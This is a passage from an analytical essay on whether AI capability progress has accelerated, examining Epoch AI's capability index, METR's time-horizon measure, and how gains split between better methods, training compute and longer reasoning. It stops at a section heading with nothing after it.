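Another possible reason is that non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their frontier gained 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year, then 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. The published rate of 6 points a year averages the two periods. Even if GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its estimated range, the earlier rate would be only about 7 points a year. If this speed-up was real, reasoning models do not account for all of the acceleration in 2024.

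### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Curves other than straight lines with a break can also describe acceleration. Epoch AI's April 2026 study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

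| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Lines split by model type | A separate line for each type | Changes with reasoning models, and the level can jump |
| Line with a possible break | One or two straight segments | Constant, or changes once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
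| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A complicated curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. The main forecast period, chosen in advance, was six months, but Epoch AI also checked forecasts for the next release and for three, nine and twelve months. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and forecasting again after each addition. It measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, which gives extra weight to large misses.

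Epoch AI also checked whether the winner depended on a few data points. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the data when it used daily values, and compared the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best-performing curves. This roughly measures which curves were close to the best, but it is not a formal statistical test.

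The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the three measures combined. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The conclusion held for all the ways Epoch AI defined the frontier, including one meant to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

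The study does not settle whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating, because on each measure several curves that keep bending upwards also forecast well. The comparison also involved some hindsight, since Epoch AI chose the curves in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had mattered.

WeirdML scores were best described by a single straight line, with no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The evidence for or against acceleration is weak because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models.

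Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Six-month gains from the published scores

Anyone can calculate gains per six months from the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

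| Date | Best model so far | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| 20 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| 20 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| 20 March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 |
| 20 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 |
| 20 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 20 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| 20 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

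An analyst who cuts the record every 20 June and 20 December gets gains of 12.7, 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points. Someone who uses 20 March and 20 September gets 10.1, 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6. Other dates, which are just as reasonable, give different histories again:

| Cut dates | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Fourth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June and 20 December, from June 2024 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
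| 15 June and 15 December, from June 2024 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 20 March and 20 September, from March 2024 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 20 April and 20 October, from April 2024 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.3 |

OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If the six-month periods are divided on the 20th, o1 counts towards the second half of 2024, and progress appears to fall by more than half in early 2025. If they are divided on the 15th, o1 counts towards early 2025, and progress appears to rise by almost 40%.

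With cutoffs in April and October, the six-month gain rises from 3.2 points to 8.3, which could be used to claim that progress became 2.6 times as fast when AI systems began to do more of the research. Moving the cutoffs to the 24th of each month raises the last gain to 11.4 points and the apparent speed-up to 3.5 times, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026. With cutoffs in June and December, the last two gains are almost equal.

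These swings are large because reasoning models set a new record only about once every seven or eight weeks. Moving one record across the boundary between two six-month periods adds points to one and subtracts the same number from the other, so a fast period tends to come next to a slow one. Dividing one period's gain by the next to look for acceleration is the calculation most sensitive to these shifts.

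Errors in the scores have a similar effect. If GPT-5.2 Pro's score is too high, the gain in late 2025 is too large and the gain in early 2026 is too small. If the models' errors are independent, which is only roughly right, the difference between those two gains has a 90% margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The gains are only about 7.5 points each, so progress could have sped up by half without showing clearly in the figures.

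The six-month gains also depend on the dates in the data. Epoch AI's earlier table, with data to December 2025, had one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later table separates a May version, at 127.2, from a September version, at 132.7. With the earlier table, the first three gains for June and December are 10.0, 6.5 and 5.2, which is a steady slowdown. The fitted trend is much less sensitive to the dates. Replacing the Gemini entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and fitting the two lines again moves the break by only a few weeks.

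Newer results extend the March and September series by one period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, gives the model an ECI of 166, about 7 points above the frontier in March. That comparison mixes two editions of the index, and linking them through GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a score in both, gives a gain of about 6.5 points. New models' scores are uncertain by about three points, so later revisions could easily change the gain to 4 or 10 points.

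The reasoning trend fitted to models up to June 2026 predicted a frontier score of 165.3 on the day Astra came out, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. Later models have scored higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top two scores by November. ECI scores up to September show no clear sign that released models improved faster once AI took on more of the research.

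Noise could still hide a modest speed-up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but the simulated rate doubled all at once, and they note that a real speed-up might be more gradual. Two to three months of real data would also usually contain only one or two new records.

### Whether newer benchmarks caused the 2024 break

Better analysis of dates cannot show whether the tests themselves changed. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as reasoning models. Most tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. He suspects that the index came to measure a different mix of skills, which produced part of the apparent acceleration.

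Suppose that models' general knowledge improves by a steady 5 points a year and their multi-step reasoning by a steady 15. A simple index made up of 90% knowledge tests and 10% reasoning tests would rise by 6 points a year. If new tests shifted the mix to 20% knowledge and 80% reasoning, the index would rise by 13 points a year, more than twice as fast, even though neither skill was improving any faster. The ECI also reduces different skills to one number, though it is not a simple average.

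Lewis finds some support for this in the slopes. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep when he removes a setting that pulls all the slopes closer together. Steeper slopes would not cause acceleration by themselves, since the formula adjusts for them when converting scores to capability. He treats them as a symptom. If reasoning models did unusually well on the new tests, the effect would appear partly as higher capability and partly as steeper slopes, because the formula includes only one kind of ability.

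The other measures in the April 2026 study also roughly fit Lewis's account. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. The mathematics index joins one set of questions from before 2024 to newer sets with steeper slopes, and its trend appears to bend less than the ECI's. The time horizon also bends, but METR's tests join easier tasks to harder ones too, so he does not count it as independent confirmation. He calls the evidence far from conclusive and admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see in the mathematics trend.

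WeirdML's shallow slope is less informative than it seems because, if the formula is right, real acceleration should bend the trend on a shallow benchmark just as it does on a steep one. It matters more that WeirdML's tasks stayed the same while the models changed. Even so, its straight line could mean either that progress did not accelerate or that training did not focus on this kind of task, which is Epoch AI's explanation.

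The faster improvement of non-reasoning models during 2024 is also ambiguous. It could reflect a change in the tests, which would affect the scores of all models, reasoning or not. But companies might instead have found better ways to train non-reasoning models that year, in which case the improvement was real.

Epoch AI's checks address other objections more fully than this one. Redrawing the frontier accounts for frequent releases, and removing models one at a time shows how much a single score affects the result, but neither check changes the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI partly concedes Lewis's point when it urges caution about mathematics and programming, because an index built mainly from the skills that companies worked on hardest will rise faster than one built from other skills.

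A model's score can vary considerably with the mix of benchmarks in an index. Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for particular subjects, and GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version, according to Jaeho Lee. The difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra on the general index but three points ahead in software engineering.

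Researchers could test Lewis's explanation by measuring knowledge and multi-step reasoning separately over the whole period. They would need reasoning questions easy enough for models from 2023 to answer sometimes, and knowledge questions hard enough to challenge models from 2026. Companies may have withdrawn some older models, but many from 2023, such as Llama 2, are free to download and run. If each skill improved along a straight line, the change of mix caused the break, but if both lines bent upwards in 2024, the acceleration was real.

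A simulation would take less work. Researchers could simulate models whose skills improve steadily, generate their scores on the same incomplete set of tests that real models took, and calculate the index in the usual way. If a break as large as the real one often appeared around 2024, the index alone would be poor evidence that progress had accelerated.

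## Measuring progress by the length of task a model can finish

The ECI gets its units from a statistical formula, so a gain of ten points has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR instead measures progress in human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

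### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people with relevant expertise. The original study used 66 software tasks that take people seconds, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a larger set of software tasks called HCAST, and a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average suited to numbers that differ by multiples. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

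METR then runs the model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, usually with the same software for running commands and editing files. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's length in human time, β is the slope of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the item response formula again, with log t as the task's difficulty and log h as the model's ability.

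Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve predicts that it will finish 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on 24-minute tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work without help. A model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

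METR plots the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay measurements or lead METR to skip a model, so the plotted frontier can leave out a model that set a record.

### Why hours seemed to work across capability regimes

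Task length is measured in hours, a unit that stays the same across capability regimes. METR can therefore plot GPT-2, which predates reasoning models by five years, on the same chart as a current agent, in terms a manager would understand. Hours also form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one model's horizon is twice another's.

The method also avoids a weakness of indexes that join several tests, where one model's inflated score can distort the links between the tests. METR places each task on the scale by timing how long people take to finish it, so no model's score affects the task's position.

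But a longer horizon can reflect higher spending as well as a better model. In the original study, METR gave models no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens, so longer reasoning could extend the horizon at a higher cost per task. The method also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If that is wrong, equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal improvements in a model.

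### From seven months to less than four

Ziegler and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later, or roughly ten and a half doublings. The paper also noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024, though few models were available to test this.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for task length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. It described the 2025 pace as perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

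METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, removing flawed ones and increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with new estimates for later models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks. But for models released since 2023 it was about 131 days, which METR described as 20% faster than its estimate from the old tasks. The two post-2023 estimates covered the same period, so the difference between them came mainly from the tasks and testing set-up.

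The latest figure is a doubling of task length every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information on METR's November update.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 1.8 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 times |
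| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 2.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| METR's November update, from Faisal | Recent models | 3.6 months | 3.2 times |

The six rows share many of the same models and tasks, so they are not independent measurements. A drop in doubling time from 4.3 months (131 days) to 3.6 months makes growth about 20% faster. Replacing tasks in the January revision changed the rate by about as much. Since METR changed its tasks again in November, these two figures are weak evidence that progress accelerated during 2026. The drop from seven months to about four is much larger. Whether it will last is uncertain, partly because companies cannot keep increasing the share of their compute spending that goes to reinforcement learning.

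### Hours or doublings

METR's chart shows exponential growth in the horizon, the length of task a model can finish, measured in hours. But Lewis points out that the percentage of METR's tasks each model completes follows a similar pattern to the logarithm of the horizon, rising along a roughly straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points.

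The reason is partly mathematical. Every model attempts the whole set of tasks, so its total score almost determines its ability in METR's formula, and that ability is the logarithm of the horizon. The connection is not true by definition, since it also depends on people's times being spread widely across the tasks. But it means that steady gains in score become accelerating gains in hours. Suppose a model scoring 50% has a one-hour horizon:

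| Score | Horizon | Hours gained since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | |
| 56% | 2 hours | 1 |
| 62% | 4 hours | 2 |
| 68% | 8 hours | 4 |
| 74% | 16 hours | 8 |

Lewis uses two Claude models to show that the last column can give strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to hours, this gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress from the earliest computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

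He admits that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and that its estimate is very uncertain. The result is less extreme for the 80% horizon, where the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. But any steady exponential eventually produces similar comparisons, because each doubling adds as many hours as all the earlier doublings combined.

He also bases his case for using the logarithm on how people work. As a task gets steadily harder for someone, the time it takes tends to grow exponentially, and a more skilled person tends to finish in some fraction of another person's time. Studies of human test-takers find this pattern, and METR's data show something like it. When both groups did maintenance tasks on METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it recruited.

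If this is right, a task's length depends on who is timed doing it, and a "two-hour task" could become a one-hour or four-hour task if METR recruited different people. The exponential curve might then reflect how human working time varies with difficulty, while the models improved at a steady rate. Lewis also finds the alternative implausible when applied to people. On METR's scale, someone who completed 70% of the tasks would have a horizon ten times as long as someone who completed 50%, but few would call the first person ten times as good an engineer.

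The case for measuring in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can take on a week-long project may be useful in ways that a model limited to one-hour jobs is not. Our intuitions may also mislead us. We hear equal multiples of sound energy as roughly equal steps in loudness, even though each step adds more energy than the last. Lewis accepts that the calculation works with either measure and that the choice is partly a matter of interpretation.

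The logarithm of task length is more useful than hours for comparing rates of progress across capability regimes. When the doubling time is constant, each six-month gain in hours is larger than the last, so progress appears to accelerate even if its source has not changed. The logarithm removes this apparent acceleration because a constant doubling time becomes a constant rate. A change in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 then nearly doubles that rate. Using a logarithmic scale does not prove that each doubling is an equal improvement in AI capability.

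### Whether the join between short and long tasks bent the trend

The break in 2024 remains after taking logarithms. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year, a few months after the break it found in the ECI. Lewis suspects that part of this acceleration comes from the join between METR's task sets. SWAA makes up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks, and HCAST makes up most of the rest. The trend in scores bends upwards at about the point where models finish the SWAA tasks and begin to make progress on HCAST.

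HCAST may separate models more sharply because its tasks need many steps. Suppose a task requires 30 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake. If its reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of finishing the task rises from 21% to 40%. The same improvement adds only two points to its score on single-step tasks. Steady progress could therefore look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST.

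METR fits one curve to each model's results on short and long tasks together, so failures on short tasks can raise the estimated horizon. Counting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the failures had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. In a modelling note, METR (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the calculation lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons. Steeper curves would have both effects.

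The timing fits Lewis's explanation less well. By October 2024 the best models had horizons of roughly 20 to 30 minutes, far above the few seconds that people need for SWAA tasks. The join could have distorted growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because the horizons of the earliest models depend almost entirely on SWAA. It is less able to explain why the doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, since the best models were well into the longer tasks in both years. But each of those doubling times is based on only a few models.

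*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

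The best models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4's release in 2023 and the end of 2024. If models were improving at a constant rate, horizons should have grown unusually quickly then and more slowly afterwards, but they grew faster afterwards. The acceleration would therefore look larger than it does in METR's chart if tasks were measured by their difficulty for AI. However, the easy stretch might come from joining the SWAA and HCAST tasks, if even a two-minute HCAST task requires skills that SWAA does not test.

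The join may therefore explain part of the difference between the seven-month trend and recent growth, but it is a weak explanation for the faster growth of 2025. Researchers could test it further by fitting the trend to HCAST alone. Lewis notes that this produced a steeper trend in the original study, as he would expect. If he is right, the 2024 break should also disappear, or at least shrink, when the short tasks are left out.

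### Errors in the human times

METR's original analysis treated each task's human time as exactly known, even when it came from only a few successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty in these times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

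The doubling time is more reliable because some errors cancel. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the number of doublings between any two models doesn't change.

An error that grows with task length does not cancel out of the growth rate. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 64 minutes would take a typical person 128 minutes, because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then be seven doublings instead of six, and the true growth rate would be about 17% higher than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the available data and asked METR for more.

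### Running out of long tasks

A model's 50% horizon is easiest to estimate when it succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others. As models began to complete nearly all of METR's tasks, the estimates became much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is more than 13 times that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, also says that the longest tasks are scarce and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) acknowledged that even the expanded task set was nearly saturated.

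The next record was even harder to measure precisely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five alone determined the horizon, and the slope was 0.6 as in the earlier example, a model that succeeded at three of them instead of two would have a horizon about 2.5 times as long.

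METR could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Getting three successful attempts at each of 30 half-hour tasks would take 45 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. Thirty 40-hour tasks would take at least 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Researchers are looking for substitutes, such as using AI judges to estimate how long a task would take. Each substitute weakens the method's original advantage, which was that the recorded times came from people who had actually done the tasks.

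Models reached the ceiling quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR extended its tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than those in the original set. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. That is around the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

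Kinniment and colleagues supplement the time horizon with an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. They also include robustness checks and diagnostics for the horizon. Fithian had recommended in October that researchers read time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly when adding longer tasks. Adding an index brings back the problem of interpreting what a point means, which measuring in hours was supposed to avoid. The more MCI and the horizon depend on the same tasks, the less evidence their agreement provides.

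The exponential trend continued on tasks whose results are easy to check, but models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

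These weaknesses limit what we can learn about AI research from the doubling time, since choosing a good question may matter as much in research as running an experiment. Data from everyday work point to a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google than METR's trend suggests.

The results on judgement describe only how well current models perform, so they do not yet show that progress there is slower. A test that every model fails cannot distinguish steady improvement below the pass mark from no improvement. METR could learn more by having its staff grade the models' proposed tests on a finer scale and giving the same assignment to older models.

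## Separating better methods from higher spending

METR and Epoch AI both track the best results that models achieve, largely ignoring what those results cost. Companies can improve a result in several ways, at very different costs. Suppose three companies each raise their model's score by ten points, and each model then gives ten billion answers at a base cost of five cents per answer. The first company spends an extra $100 million on training with more text, which adds one cent per answer. The second lets its model reason ten times as long, which raises the cost per answer to 50 cents and the total bill by $4.5 billion. The third finds a better training method, and its only extra expense is its researchers' salaries.

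All three would show the same gain on a benchmark. But the second model is worth using only where a better answer is worth an extra 45 cents, and if its developer repeated the tenfold increase more than a few times, a person would be cheaper.

### Dividing a gain among its sources

Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount. We can therefore write a gain in capability, ΔC, as a sum:

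ΔC = p × Δlog P + r × Δlog R + i × Δlog I + M.

P is pretraining compute, R is reinforcement learning compute, and I is inference compute per task. Δ means the change over the period. The weights p, r and i are the points gained from a tenfold increase in each kind of compute, and M is the gain from better methods.

Better methods mostly work by getting more capability from the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this efficiency as two separate quantities, one that multiplies training compute and one that multiplies inference compute. A new method that doubles training efficiency adds as much capability as doubling the training compute would. Researchers call training compute multiplied by training efficiency "effective compute".

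The formula is easy to write but hard to fill in, because all four sources have grown together. Take an invented year in which an index rises by 14 points while pretraining compute grows 4 times, reinforcement learning compute 100 times and inference compute 10 times. Two quite different accounts fit:

| Source | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, ×4 | 3 points | 3 points |
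| Reinforcement learning compute, ×100 | 6 points | 2 points |
| Inference compute, ×10 | 3 points | 5 points |
| Better methods | 2 points | 4 points |
| Total | 14 points | 14 points |
| Total next year if reinforcement learning compute grows only ×4 | 9.8 points | 12.6 points |

If all the inputs grew together every year, more years of data would not help separate their effects. An analyst needs models that differ in only one input, or a year when one input stops growing. Companies also rarely publish their inputs.

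Small differences in the assumed weights can change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with training compute within one family of models, then attributed the remaining gains to better methods. They estimated that the best available methods improved 8× per year using the slope from Meta's first LLaMA models (0.18), but 4× per year using the slope from LLaMA 2 (0.20).

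The sum also assumes that the sources act independently, which they often don't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Someone who only scaled up the Transformer would therefore appear to have improved the method fourfold. The paper attributes 88% of its reconstructed efficiency gains, measured logarithmically, to innovations whose benefit depends on scale in this way. That figure is an extrapolation from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large.

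### Progress at a fixed price

An easier question is how fast models improve for a user who never pays more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI. Its largest sample is 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. It has only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test.

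A revised version of the paper measures progress in log-odds, as the item response formula does. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. In that sample, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.30 units a year. Adjusted for price, the rise was 0.68 units a year, about half as much. A tenfold increase in price was associated with a further 0.57 units.

These coefficients imply that the typical price in the sample rose about twelvefold a year. For a model that starts at 50% and costs eight cents to test, roughly the median price, the two rates look like this:

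| | Start | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at any price | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| Price of that score | $0.08 | $0.28 | $0.98 |
| Score at a fixed price of $0.08 | 50% | 58% | 66% |

The estimated rate of progress is 16 points per six months without adjusting for price, and 8 with price held fixed. The standard error on the unadjusted rate is 0.22, so progress at a fixed price could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70% of that rate.

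The result is also weaker on other benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found that record-setting models improved 48% faster than the price-adjusted trend on GPQA-Diamond, but only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the mock AIME, a ten-cent model took only about three months to match a one-dollar model's score.

The effects of price and date also can't be separated using the record-setting models alone, because there are few of them and the price of record performance rose steadily over time. Only seven have GPQA-Diamond data, and their trend is 1.00 with or without the adjustment for price. On the mathematics test there are five, and the calculation even implies that paying more lowers the score.

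The fixed-price rate excludes gains from higher spending per answer, but it still mixes gains from better methods with gains from higher spending on training. Companies often train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one, a technique called distillation. The small model's improvement then counts as progress at a fixed price to the user, even though it depended on a bigger training run.

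### How much came from longer reasoning

This problem is greatest for reasoning models, because they changed both training and the length of answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converted their advantage into pretraining compute. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models and estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on GPQA-Diamond, and around ten times across several benchmarks and pairs of models, with a wide range.

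To divide this gain, Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. It attributed the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended reasoning to the training, and the rest to longer reasoning. The two contributions were roughly equal, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each.

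Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, used the same models and data but got a different answer. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of what Epoch AI had credited to training came from longer answers. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths, extended it back to the older model's length and compared the two models' scores at that length.

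| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's comparison better isolates the effect of length because it holds the number of tokens fixed. Epoch AI divides a multiple of compute while Ord divides percentage points, so their shares would differ somewhat even if they agreed about everything else. Both analyses depend on the same guess about which model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built from.

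Neither split shows what would have happened without reinforcement learning, because the training made long reasoning useful. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained only two points on the MATH questions if told to write thirty times as much. Counting longer answers first would then credit two points to length and 32 to training. Ord counts training first and gets nearly the reverse from the same pair of models. His figures are more useful for working out who pays, because most of the gain arrived only when users paid for many more tokens.

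### How well reinforcement learning scales

Ord also estimated the gains from more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted AIME scores against training compute and against inference compute. In Ord's reading, as summarised in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. Ord found roughly the same relationship between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5.

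Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning was often the more efficient option but gives the 10,000 figure little weight, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and there are few data points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, at much smaller scales, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning in 2024, when that stage was a small part of its training costs.

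*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, worth perhaps three bits of information late in training. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks, before it learns whether it succeeded, and that feedback provides at most one bit. These figures are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that models may learn much less in either case. Some bits are also much more useful than others.

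He suspects that the difference affects how broadly models improve. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody had specifically chosen, so a higher score on one test usually came with improvements in untested areas. Reinforcement learning may improve mainly the skills that companies train. If so, we could infer less about a model's other abilities from ten points gained in 2025 than from ten points gained in 2022. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, but benchmarks favour the self-contained, checkable tasks that suit this training.

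### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

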